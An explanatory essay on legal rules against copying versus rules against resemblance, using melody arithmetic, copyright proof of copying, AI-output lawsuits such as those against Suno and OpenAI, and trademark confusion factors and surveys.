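# Prohibiting resemblance: how rules against imitation are stated, tested and enforced when nothing need have been copied

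## Rules against copying and rules against resemblance

A rule against imitation forbids making something too similar to someone else's melody, picture, brand name or voice. Copyright law, trademark law and the right of publicity (a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or identity) all contain such rules, and some AI developers now write their own. Some of these rules forbid copying, which depends on where a work came from, while others forbid resemblance, which depends on the work itself. The difference often hardly matters, because a close likeness usually means that somebody copied. Melodies are a good case for studying when the two differ, because they can be counted.

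There are 8^12, or about 68.7 billion, possible twelve-note tunes if every note is one of the eight pitches of a major scale (counting the top of the octave). If a machine picks among them at random, any two picks match with probability 1 in 68.7 billion. But n picks contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of a match grows roughly with the square of n and reaches one half at about n = 1.18 × √(8^12), or roughly 309,000 tunes. This is the birthday problem, better known from the fact that 23 people in a room have slightly better than even odds of a shared birthday. An even chance of matching one particular tune takes about 47.6 billion picks. Pure chance therefore poses little risk to a given songwriter, though it will still produce some matches among all the songwriters in the world.

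Real tunes also resemble one another more than random ones do, so the first match comes sooner. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, report that the pop melodies they studied consist entirely of short snippets found in many other songs, especially if rhythm is ignored. McBride and Fitch (2026), in *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints*, found that the most common pitches in Irish dance music are also the least likely to change between versions of a tune. If two real tunes matched a hundred times as often as two random ones, the figure of 309,000 would fall to about 31,000.

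In 2019 Damien Riehl, a copyright lawyer who also writes music and software, and Noah Rubin, a fellow musician and programmer, set out to generate every possible pop melody by computer. According to Input's *Algorithm found every possible pop melody*, their program produced 300,000 tunes a second, fast enough to generate 68.7 billion in under three days. They called the project All the Music and saved the tunes as MIDI files, a digital form of sheet music. They gave up any rights in the tunes through Creative Commons Zero, a waiver that places work in the public domain. Lawsuits over accidental infringement had frustrated them, according to Creative Commons' *Open Minds Podcast* (2022).

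All the Music's *FAQs* give the example of two songwriters, Adam and Beth, who write the same tune, though Beth has never heard Adam's. In theory copyright law lets both keep their work, but Beth has to prove to a jury that she did not copy, which can cost millions of dollars. Riehl and Rubin argue that their project gives Beth a defence either way. If machine-made tunes can be copyrighted, the project owned this one before Adam did and has given it away. If they cannot, it is because a tune is only a string of numbers, which nobody can own because "numbers are facts", as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Every Pop Melody Possible Is Now in the Public Domain* (2020) quoted Riehl.

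It is doubtful that this works as law. Huber (2026) replies in *Falling Flat* that US copyright law does not recognize machines as authors, that lawyers and musicologists do not treat melody as "just math", and that most of the catalogue would lack the originality copyright requires. In Huber's view, the project does not free existing melodies or do much to lower a musician's risk of being sued. The argument that melodies are numbers and therefore facts would also make any novel a fact, since a novel is a finite string of letters. Riehl and Rubin answer that there are 1.6 quadrillion possible three-word English phrases and only 512 three-note tunes on eight pitches, so only the tunes will be duplicated by accident. That is a fair point, but it depends on how few tunes are possible, not on whether melodies are facts. In *471 billion melodies*, on his website, Riehl credits the project's argument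 with later courtroom wins for Katy Perry, Led Zeppelin and Ed Sheeran, though a jury had already sided with Led Zeppelin in 2016, before the project began.

The catalogue is more useful as a test case for the two sorts of rule. A person breaks a copying rule only by deriving an output from the protected thing, but breaks a resemblance rule by making anything similar enough to it, whatever its origin. Suppose Riehl and Rubin had kept their tunes and held enforceable rights in them. A copying rule would affect almost nobody, because almost nobody takes tunes from a hard drive of MIDI files when writing songs. Under a resemblance rule, they could forbid every twelve-note tune in the octave that anyone wrote from then on.

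Asay (2020), in *Independent Creation in a World of AI*, gives the textbook example of a rule against copying: someone who produced the Harry Potter series in nearly identical form, without drawing on J.K. Rowling's books, would infringe nothing and would own a copyright in the duplicate. Copyright law requires similarity as well as copying, so a resemblance rule with the same similarity threshold forbids everything that such a copying rule forbids, as well as coincidental resemblance.

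The two kinds of rule also require different evidence. Anyone with both tunes in hand can apply a resemblance rule, but applying a copying rule requires facts from outside the work, because the notes don't show whether their writer had heard the other tune. Riehl and Rubin make the related point that nobody can tell from a tune alone whether a person or a program wrote it.

### What a rule has to fix

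Nobody can apply "Do not imitate" as a rule until seven things are settled. The right-hand column shows how each is settled for an invented music library that screens the tunes people send it.

| Part | What it settles | The music library |
|---|---|---|
| Protected set | Which works, marks or persons nobody may imitate | The million tunes already in the library |
| Comparator | Who or what judges similarity | A program that compares pitches in order |
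| Threshold | How much similarity breaks the rule | Eleven of twelve notes agree |
| Condition on origin | Whether it matters how the likeness arose | None, so coincidence counts |
| Audience | Whose perception the comparator stands in for | Ordinary listeners |
| Exceptions | Which likenesses the rule lets pass | Scales, traditional tunes, parody |
| Remedy | What follows a breach | The library rejects the tune |

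Lowering the threshold slightly produces many more chance matches. If senders submit a million random tunes, none of them copied, the library should expect about 15 exact matches with the million it holds. A threshold of eleven notes in twelve raises the expected number to about 1,240, because 84 other tunes differ from any given tune in exactly one note. At ten notes in twelve, it is around 48,000.

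The comparator matters just as much. McBride and Fitch ran a standard sequence-matching program from biology on two large collections of folk tunes, using pitch but not rhythm. It found 71% of the related pairs in an online collection of Irish tunes but only 42% in the Dutch Meertens collection. Among the pairs that passed its first filter, though, its similarity score separated related tunes from unrelated ones almost perfectly. So a comparator that uses only pitch can identify close relatives precisely while missing distant ones.

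A program that compares pitches can also flag resemblances that many listeners miss. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" and the alphabet song share one melody, and Riehl and Rubin report that this surprises many people who have known all three for decades. A rule meant to track what ordinary listeners notice arguably should not treat these songs as similar.

### How likeness arises without copying

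The random-tune arithmetic covers only luck. Most uncopied resemblance has a cause, and there are at least four that a rule-maker should know about.

One cause of resemblance without copying is shared constraints, because people who work within the same narrow limits tend to produce similar things. In *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, Frieler and Riedemann (2009) asked participants to invent short, catchy melodies over a backing track with a very common chord sequence. They compared the melodies with each other and with five hit songs built on the same chords. They found at least two pairs of highly similar melodies in both comparisons and, on closer analysis, concluded that independent re-creation may have occurred. The matches between participants are better evidence of this, since participants may well have heard the hits.

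Two works can also resemble each other because both derive from a third. Irish players pass tunes on by ear, with accidental and deliberate changes, which produces what McBride and Fitch call tune families, groups of variants with a common melodic history. Two players may have near-identical versions though neither has heard the other. A rule against copying would cover one player's version if the protected set includes the earlier tune from which both derive, but not if it includes only the other player's version.

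The other two causes involve generative models, the programs behind AI chatbots and image generators. A generative model consists mainly of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer goes through examples and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting something, such as the next word of a text or the picture under a layer of added noise. Afterwards, a user types a request, called a prompt, and the model computes an output from the prompt, the parameters and some randomness, without looking anything up in the training examples. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on about 2.3 billion captioned images and had 890 million parameters, fewer than one for every two images, so it cannot have kept them all. It can still keep some in a form it can reproduce, which is called memorization.

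A third route to resemblance is through patterns abstracted from many examples, since training mostly retains what those examples have in common. This is harmless when the pattern is a genre's. A song that a model assembles from common chord progressions and drum patterns will sound like many others, and *Why AI-Generated Music Deserves the Same Copyright Rules as Everyone Else* points out that this is not evidence of copying any one of them.

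Learning what many pictures have in common is less harmless when they show a cartoon character. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. A thousand different drawings labeled "Snoopy" have little in common except Snoopy, so the model learns the character. Sag asked the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney for Snoopy on a red doghouse with Christmas lights. He could find no existing picture that matched the results, but they were probably still infringing. When he described a particular Salvador Dalí painting instead, both systems returned generic Dalí pastiche that looked little like the original.

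Whether the model copied depends on whether the rule protects a list of drawings or the character itself. The model copied no single drawing, but its output is plainly derived from the character. The rule's definition of the protected set has to specify which is protected, because evidence about the training run can't settle that.

The last route is through another model's output. Suppose model A learns from a novelist's books, and model B learns only from text that A produced. B may then write in the novelist's manner although none of the books was in its training data. There is little evidence, however, that this explains similarities between today's models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and scored how close the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they report in most detail, average similarity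 between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same self-help motto word for word, and even models from unrelated companies, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

Some of that similarity also arises just because the texts answer the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity, since same-prompt pairs in the original study crossed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some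 convergence is also visible without a similarity score. Of 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% used a river.

They had no human answers to compare with these. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews research finding that models' answers on standardized creativity tests resemble each other more than people's do. But people called time a river long before language models existed. A shared stock of human writing would explain the metaphor as well as training on each other's output would, and the sentence alone doesn't show which one it came from.

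Asay (2020) argued that independent creation had rarely mattered in copyright disputes because two people seldom write the same thing. He expected it to become common with AI systems that were built with the same public techniques and given similar inputs. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that generative AI now puts considerable strain on copyright's substantial similarity test, which is meant to establish whether a later work took enough protected expression from an earlier one to infringe.

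### Which harms depend on origin

The harm a rule is meant to prevent determines whether it should matter that something was copied. A shopper who buys the wrong tea because two boxes look alike is equally misled whether or not the second designer had seen the first box. A song can also draw listeners away from another song that its writer never heard, though ordinary competition reduces sales too, so this harm seldom justifies a ban by itself. Similarly, a voice that the public mistakes for a certain broadcaster's trades on that broadcaster's name even if it came from somebody who happens to sound similar. Whether the voice was copied may therefore not be the only question in cases like the dispute over the voice of NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken conversation.

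Taking another person's labour is different. Beth worked out her tune at the piano, so she did not save effort by using Adam's work, even though the notes came out the same.

A rule that suits one of these harms will work badly for another. A copying rule meant to prevent mistaken purchases allows every coincidental look-alike, and a resemblance rule meant to protect labour punishes Beth, even though she took nobody's. A resemblance rule is also harder for her to obey. She can comply with a copying rule just by doing her own work, but a resemblance rule requires her to check her tune against every protected one. Nobody can do that by ear, and a computer can do it only if someone supplies a list of the protected tunes.

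## How copyright law proves that a similar work was copied

Under a rule against copying, Beth doesn't have to check her tune against everyone else's, but if Adam sues, a court still has to work out where her tune came from. In the United States, Adam formally bears the burden of proof. He has to show that he owns a valid copyright, that Beth copied his tune, and that she took more than a trivial amount of protected expression, meaning how he expressed an idea rather than the idea itself.

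Ownership is usually the easiest of these to prove, because a work only has to originate with its author and show a little creativity. Lemley notes that the Copyright Office won't register titles or short phrases. One court has treated six words as enough, but Lemley thinks it was wrong.

Proof of copying does not by itself prove infringement. In Feist v. Rural (1991), a telephone company had planted made-up entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival's, which left no real doubt that the rival had copied. The Supreme Court still ruled for the rival, because names and phone numbers are facts and listing them alphabetically is not an original arrangement.

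Even a perfect match doesn't prove infringement, because independent creation is a complete defence, as in Asay's example of an independently written duplicate of the Harry Potter series.

### Access and similarity

When a defendant denies copying, courts usually infer it from similarity and access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work. Because similarity is used here as evidence that copying occurred, even unprotected details count, like the planted phone entries. Confusingly, courts often use "substantial similarity" both for this evidence and for the later question of whether the defendant took enough protected expression.

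The inference works like any other from an effect to its cause:

odds of copying after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of such a match if Beth copied ÷ chance if she did not)

Suppose that one songwriter in a thousand in Beth's position would have copied Adam's tune, and that a copier always reproduces all twelve notes. If everyone else wrote random tunes on eight pitches, a full match would put the odds of copying at about 69 million to 1. If the twelve notes are a stock phrase that one songwriter in a thousand would write without copying, the odds are only about even. Courts don't do this calculation, but it shows why testimony about how common a phrase is can matter more than testimony about how closely two songs match.

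Some courts accept a very close match, which they call striking similarity, in place of separate evidence of access. In Ty v. GMA (1997), the maker of Beanie Babies sued over a toy pig almost identical to its own. Judge Richard Posner treated the likeness as evidence that GMA had seen Ty's pig. He also considered an innocent explanation, that both toys might derive from something in the public domain. But neither toy looked much like a real pig, and GMA had not pointed to any other pig that would explain the likeness.

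Courts have sometimes let cases with very weak evidence of access go to a jury. In Arnstein v. Porter (1946), a songwriter accused Cole Porter of using "stooges" to steal songs. The appeals court found parts of the story far-fetched but sent the case to a jury, which sided with Porter. Lemley doubts that such a claim would reach a jury today.

Evidence of access to published work is now easy to find, because so much is online. Lemley concludes that disputes about copying now depend on similarity in practice. Clark Asay's 2022 study of court opinions, which Lemley cites, appears to contradict this. Of the opinions that decided whether the defendant had copied, just over 52% relied on access alone and only a little over 25% assessed similarity. Lemley suspects that many of those defendants never disputed the similarity. If so, the figures show little about what courts do when they have to infer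 copying from similarity.

Even an honest defendant may be wrong about where a tune came from. "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, repeats one short phrase four times and then another four times. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970) follows nearly the same pattern. In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), Judge Richard Owen thought that neither phrase was new but that the pattern was highly unusual. He believed that Harrison hadn't copied deliberately, but still found infringement. He reasoned that the tune had appealed to Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked in a song" that Harrison no longer consciously remembered. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1983.

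That may well be what happened to Harrison, but subconscious copying is very hard to disprove. A person who copied subconsciously could sincerely deny it, and no witness can testify to what somebody has forgotten. For a famous song, a rule against copying therefore comes close to a rule against resemblance, because nearly anyone could have heard the song.

The legal scholar Christopher Buccafusco argues that most supposed independent creation is subconscious copying. Lemley replies that many inventors have reached the same invention independently, but inventors work under technical constraints that songwriters mostly don't face. An experiment by Frieler and Riedemann is more relevant to songwriting. People given the same chords invented similar melodies, which suggests that Buccafusco overstates his case, at least for short tunes in a narrow style.

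### The inverse ratio rule

For about four decades the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the inverse ratio rule, under which a plaintiff with stronger evidence of access needed to show less similarity. The rule is sound for inferring copying, because access makes copying more likely even before the works are compared. But courts also let it influence whether they found that the defendant had taken enough protected expression, which makes no sense, because how much of Adam's tune appears in Beth's doesn't depend on how easily she could have heard it.

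The Ninth Circuit abandoned the rule in Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin (2020), a dispute over whether the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" was copied from Spirit's "Taurus". A jury had found in 2016 that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two songs weren't substantially similar. The appeals court upheld the verdict, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The judges reasoned that a plaintiff can establish access just by showing that a work is available on demand through services like YouTube, Netflix and Spotify, so the rule favored owners of the most widely available works. They still allowed access as circumstantial evidence of copying.

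Shyamkrishna Balganesh and Peter Menell argued in *Proving Copying* (2022) that the court was wrong to drop the sliding scale. Lemley thinks they overlook the problem of universal access. The two positions can be reconciled, because access is evidence of copying only when some people have it and others don't. If only ten people ever heard a demo tape and Beth was one of them, that is strong evidence that she copied it, but having a Spotify account is almost no evidence that she copied a song on Spotify.

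### Filtering out what function and convention explain

Once a plaintiff has proved copying, the court has to separate protected expression from everything else the two works share. The most explicit method comes from a software case, Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), in which the federal appeals court in New York set out three steps called abstraction, filtration and comparison.

A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai took the code of a program called ADAPTER and used it for about 30% of Altai's OSCAR 3.4. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers rewrite those parts without the ADAPTER code, and released the result as OSCAR 3.5. Altai accepted that it owed damages for the earlier version. For OSCAR 3.5, the trial judge assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, so the outcome depended on what the programs had in common.

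Abstraction means describing the program at several levels of generality, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. At each level, filtration removes whatever efficiency, outside requirements or the public domain can explain. In the comparison step, the court looks only at what remains and considers how much it matters to the plaintiff's program.

| Level | Similarity of OSCAR 3.5 to ADAPTER | What remained after filtration |
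|---|---|---|
| Code | None of significance after the rewrite | Nothing |
| Parameter lists and macros (the data that parts of a program exchange, and reusable snippets) | Some overlap | A few items, too few to matter |
| Services the program supplies | Considerable overlap | Nothing, because the operating system and connected programs dictated the list |
| Overall organization | Similar | Nothing, because the layout was obvious to anyone who knew the program's job |

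Altai therefore won on OSCAR 3.5. Most of the similarity that filtration removed was also poor evidence of copying, because a programmer who had never seen ADAPTER would have met the same requirements in much the same way. But unprotected material can be excellent evidence of copying, as the planted entries in the phone directory were.

Filtration can also remove too much. Each of the two phrases in "He's So Fine" was ordinary, so a court that filtered them out one at a time would have had nothing left to compare with "My Sweet Lord". Filtering a novel word by word would also leave nothing. Courts therefore also protect an original selection and arrangement of ordinary parts, but they have no formula for how finely to divide a work before filtering it, and the choice can decide a case.

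### What changes with generative AI

A developer who trains a model on much of the web has had access to nearly everything published there. The evidence of access is then equally strong whether the model copied a song or produced a similar one by accident, so it no longer helps to distinguish the two.

Training records are more informative, but plaintiffs may have to sue to see them. When Universal, Sony and Warner labels sued the AI music generator Suno in June 2024, they named only 560 recordings as examples, because Suno wouldn't disclose its training data. The labels later got access to the data through the court process, and according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), they identified more than 60,000 further recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* quotes a court filing of September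 1, 2026, in which Suno admitted that it had obtained audio from YouTube for training.

Such an admission can remove the need to infer what a model was trained on. It doesn't prove that a particular song the model generates derives from a particular recording, especially since Suno had described its training set as tens of millions of recordings.

Lemley considers a different sort of copying, between two people who use the same AI system. If both ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach, they will probably get somewhat similar pictures because they used the same idea and the same model. Lemley argues that if copyright protects anything here, it is the creativity in a detailed prompt, so a court would have to decide whether one user copied the other's prompt. Similar pictures are weak evidence of such copying. Even identical prompts may be a coincidence,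 because prompts are short. And someone who does copy a prompt may get quite a different picture, because the generator adds randomness.

Lemley concludes that access should matter more in such cases and similarity less. Prompts are usually private, so evidence that the defendant had seen one would again be informative. Lemley accepts that this makes Balganesh and Menell's account of access more relevant. But the argument depends on prompts being copyrightable, which is doubtful. The Copyright Office refused to register one image whose maker had revised the prompt more than 600 times, partly because the maker would not disclaim the parts that the AI had produced.

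The argument also doesn't carry over to likenesses between an output and a human-made work in the training data. Lemley, who was defending Stability AI in a copyright suit at the time, expected these to be rare. In his own example, researchers asked ChatGPT for a story about children at a wizarding school, and the result had little in common with Harry Potter. When they supplied the first paragraph of the first book, ChatGPT produced several pages of it almost verbatim. Neither a shared idea nor a one-paragraph prompt can explain those pages. So Lemley seems right about brief, generic requests, but a long and specific match is still strong evidence that the model retained the text.

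Lemley rejects applying Buccafusco's theory to AI systems because they have no subconscious to copy with. That is true, but memorization can have the same effect as Harrison's forgotten memory, since a user may receive somebody else's song without anyone intending it.

### Rulings on AI outputs

Most American rulings on outputs so far have come at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the claim could succeed. These rulings show what a plaintiff has to allege, which is much less than what a plaintiff has to prove.

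On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss a claim by George R.R. Martin, David Baldacci and other authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that Stein relied on two outputs about Martin's novels. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes Stein as writing that one summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work" through its plot, characters and themes. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup reads the decision as holding that even a condensed version can take protected expression if it captures how an author selected and arranged those elements.

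Matthew Sag objects that this undermines the distinction between ideas and expression. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, he warns that under Stein's reasoning, short summaries of popular fiction very likely infringe unless they are protected by fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses. That would affect thousands of Wikipedia articles. The objection is strongest for a summary of a few sentences, which keeps little besides premise and theme. A long outline that follows a novel's events in order, with its characters, takes much more from the novel.

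It is implausible that ChatGPT invented Martin's characters independently. But it may have learned a plot from reviews and encyclopedia entries as well as from the novels, so an accurate summary by itself doesn't prove which of them it came from. Ervin Cohen & Jessup report that the court left how the model produces such outputs to a later factual inquiry.

News publishers survived a similar motion in November 2025, in Advance Local Media v. Cohere, although summaries of news should be harder to challenge because most of what they repeat is fact. The AI company Cohere argued that its summaries overlapped with the articles only in unprotected facts. The court agreed that facts are free to use but let the claim proceed, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the outputs also followed the articles' original presentation of those facts. Mondaq's *Déjà Sue* notes that some outputs allegedly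 copied whole paragraphs. The court declined to make any percentage of copied text decisive, so developers can't derive a safe threshold from the ruling.

Copying may be easier to prove against Cohere than against a developer whose model works from its parameters alone. Cohere's system can use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and gives them to the model with the user's request. If a log records that the system fetched an article just before summarizing it, nobody has to infer access from similarity. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the system often made up an article and attached the publisher's name to it when retrieval was turned off.

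The 2026 rulings differ on how specific a plaintiff has to be. In May, Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed independent musicians' claim that Udio, another AI music generator, had prepared derivative works from their songs, though MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that they may amend it. Days later, Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, observed that judges still required plausible allegations of substantial similarity for such claims. Whitford added that this also helps defendants argue that training is fair use, since infringing outputs could weaken that argument.

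Judge Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts was more lenient in Justice v. Suno, a case brought by the country musician Tony Justice and others. The plaintiffs identified no Suno output that resembled one of their own songs. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, they offered around 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs, and comments by Suno's chief executive that its model could replicate real artists' vocals and songs. Saylor found this enough to make an output resembling one of the plaintiffs' songs plausible. Musicologize's *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* criticizes the claim for not identifying such an output. That omission would matter a great deal at trial, since a model that can reproduce one song may be unable to reproduce another.

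In *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*, Loupia (2026) reports two more specific suits from November 2026. Eminem's publisher alleges that Suno's songs copy his lyrics, which a court can compare line by line, and Elvis Presley's rights holders allege imitation of his voice.

None of these American orders ended a case, so the losing side would ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

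The Regional Court in Munich went further in November 2025, when it decided GEMA v OpenAI on the merits. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, much as an American court would reason from striking similarity. It inferred that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and held that this was itself a reproduction under German copyright law, separate from the copies in the outputs.

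It is hard to dispute that the model had learned the lyrics from its training data. It is more contestable whether parameters that can generate a text are a copy of it. A week earlier, the English High Court had held in Getty Images v Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's parameters were not an infringing copy. On the Munich court's view, a developer can infringe before any user asks for the song. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the court issued it. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that a Munich court has since ruled for GEMA against Suno too, and that Suno was considering an appeal.

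### The suit over Suno's v6 models

A lawsuit now raises the problem of a model that learns from another model's output. On September 9, 2026, Suno released v6, a new generation of models, after signing licensing deals with Warner Music, BMG and Believe. Suno said the training data "doesn't include data from Universal [Music Group] or Sony" (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*). Nine days later, Universal and Sony labels sued Suno over 60,202 recordings. They sued separately because Judge Saylor had refused to let them add a similar number of works to their 2024 case.

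The labels argue that Suno copied their recordings to build its older models, then trained v6 on songs those models generated. The complaint describes this as knowledge distillation, or training a new model to reproduce the learned behavior of an earlier one. The labels contend that training on an infringing model's output merely disguises the infringement and makes v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". As Schwarzkopp reports, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, had said on a podcast that v6 drew on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages would come to about $9 billion.

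Suno calls the accusations fundamentally flawed in fact and in law. It says it trained v6 on licensed content, interactions that include its users' contributions and preference signals, and what its team had learned. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) explains that the labels take "interactions" to mean songs from the old models as well as users' reactions to them. Schwarzkopp's *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (2026) concludes that the two sides disagree much more about whether Suno's conduct was legal than about what Suno did.

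Copying indirectly is not a defence in itself, since somebody who copies a pirated edition of a novel still copies the novel. But the later work has to contain protected expression from the original. If v6 learned from old outputs only that listeners like a louder second chorus, it took nothing that copyright protects. The phrase about the poisoned tree comes from criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. It doesn't replace proof that v6 contains or reproduces the labels' recordings. The labels may have a better argument that Suno owes them money for the original copying, including any commercial advantage that copying gave v6.

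Similar-sounding music won't prove the labels' case either. They are suing over recordings, and the US Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates an old one if all its sounds were recorded independently. Whether a model's output meets that condition is open to argument. The most useful evidence would be a v6 output that closely reproduces one of the 60,202 recordings. Even then, the labels would have to rule out the possibility that a user had uploaded the recording to Suno.

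## How trademark law tests for confusion

Universal and Sony have to trace Suno's songs back to their own recordings because copyright law forbids only copying. Trademark law doesn't require proof of copying. In the late 1960s a boat builder named Nescher chose the name Sleekcraft for a line of fast boats, without knowing that another company already sold boats as Slickcraft. Slickcraft's owner sued. In AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats (1979), the Ninth Circuit accepted that Nescher had acted in good faith and still ruled that the name infringed.

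American trademark law forbids a business to use a name, logo or package design that is likely to confuse buyers about who makes its goods or whether it is connected with another company. Lawyers call this likelihood of confusion. Independent creation defeats a copyright claim but not a trademark claim, because it does not change what buyers think when they see the product. The rule is much narrower than a ban on similar names. Delta Faucet and Delta Air Lines can share a word because hardly anyone expects an airline to make taps.

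### The eight factors

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for judging whether confusion is likely. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, takes its list from Polaroid v. Polarad (1961), and the Ninth Circuit takes its list from the Sleekcraft case. The lists overlap heavily, though Polaroid's, unlike Sleekcraft's, includes the quality of the defendant's product.

| Factor | What it concerns | What the court found in Sleekcraft |
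|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | The output | The names looked and sounded alike, and meant much the same |
| Strength of the older mark | The market | Slickcraft was fairly weak, because it hints at a quality of the boats |
| Closeness of the goods | The market | Family boats and racing boats are closely related |
| Actual confusion | The market | There was some, but little for the number of boats sold |
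| Sales channels | The market | Both companies sold through similar dealers |
| Care that buyers take | The market | Buyers of expensive boats are careful, but can still be wrong |
| Likely expansion | The market | Both companies were widening their ranges |
| Defendant's intent | The defendant | Nescher acted in good faith |

Only one of the eight factors, similarity, concerns the name that the defendant created. Applying the other seven requires knowing about the boats or their buyers, as well as the two names.

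Strength on one factor can also make up for weakness on another. Because Slickcraft was a weak mark, AMF needed very similar names and closely related goods to win. The Ninth Circuit abandoned a similar sliding scale, the inverse ratio rule, in copyright cases, but a sliding scale makes sense in trademark cases because the similarity of two names and the closeness of two products both affect the chance that a buyer will make a mistake.

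The legal scholar Barton Beebe studied how judges use these lists in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006). He coded 331 federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of one. A few factors decided most cases, and similarity of the marks mattered most by far. When a judge ruled without a jury, or on an early request for an injunction, finding the marks dissimilar was enough to defeat the claim.

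Beebe's data do not quite show that judges ignore the market. Owners seldom sue over the same name in an unrelated business, so most cases that reach an opinion involve goods that are at least somewhat related. Judges may also decide on one or two factors and then score the others to match, as Beebe suspected. Either effect would make similarity look more decisive than it would be in a random sample of similar names.

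He also found that when judges decided a defendant had acted in bad faith, they almost always found confusion too. This makes some sense, since a company that sets out to fool buyers may know how to do it. But it means that evidence of deliberate copying can decide a trademark case in practice, even though the law doesn't require any and an honest defendant can still lose, as Nescher did.

### Measuring confusion with surveys

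Buyers who don't discover their mistake can't report it, so companies sometimes commission surveys to show that buyers would be confused. Two formats are common, each named after a case.

In the Eveready survey format, an interviewer shows people the defendant's product alone and asks who makes it, why they think so, and what else that company makes. The format comes from Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready (1976), in which the owner of Eveready batteries sued a company selling Ever-Ready lamps and bulbs. Few people had heard of Union Carbide, but many thought the maker of the lamps also made batteries, and the appeals court counted this as confusion.

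The Squirt survey format comes from a 1980 dispute over two soft drinks, Squirt and Quirst. The interviewer presents both brands and asks whether the same company or different companies make them. The format can detect confusion over a little-known brand that people wouldn't name unprompted. It can also create confusion, because showing people two products together and asking about a connection suggests there may be one. The format suits goods that buyers see side by side, such as drinks on a supermarket shelf.

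Both formats need a control group because some people name the market leader whatever they see, and others guess. The researcher shows a second group a version of the product without the disputed feature, then subtracts the share of that group who make the same mistake from the share in the first group.

Suppose a company sells tea in a green box with a gold heron on it, and sues a rival whose green box has a gold crane. Of 200 tea buyers who see the rival's box, 54 (27%) think the heron company made it. Of 200 others who see the same box without the crane, 24 (12%) think so. Net confusion is the difference, 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 7.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 23 points.

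American courts have no fixed threshold for net confusion. They usually treat a figure above about 25% as strong evidence for the plaintiff and a figure below 10% as evidence for the defendant. A result of 15% can support a claim if the other factors do too. In a 1976 case between the makers of Beefeater gin and a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater, the appeals court refused to dismiss 15% as small. In Henri's v. Kraft (1983), a dispute over the names Yogowhip and Miracle Whip, 7.6% counted against Kraft. But surveys of that period often had no control group, so a result of 15% then could be much weaker evidence than net confusion of 15% is now.

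The choice of control can matter more than the number of people interviewed. Here is how the tea survey might come out with three different control boxes, if 27% of the test group are confused each time:

| Control box | Confused in control group | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white box with a different name | 4% | 23% |
| The rival's green box without the bird | 12% | 15% |
| The rival's green box with a gold stork | 21% | 6% |

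The white box makes the plaintiff's case look too strong. It removes the green as well as the crane, so the net figure includes mistakes people made because of the color. If many tea companies use green boxes, the rival should be free to use one too. The stork makes the case look too weak, because it is also a long-legged gold bird, and using it as the control subtracts some of the confusion the survey is meant to measure.

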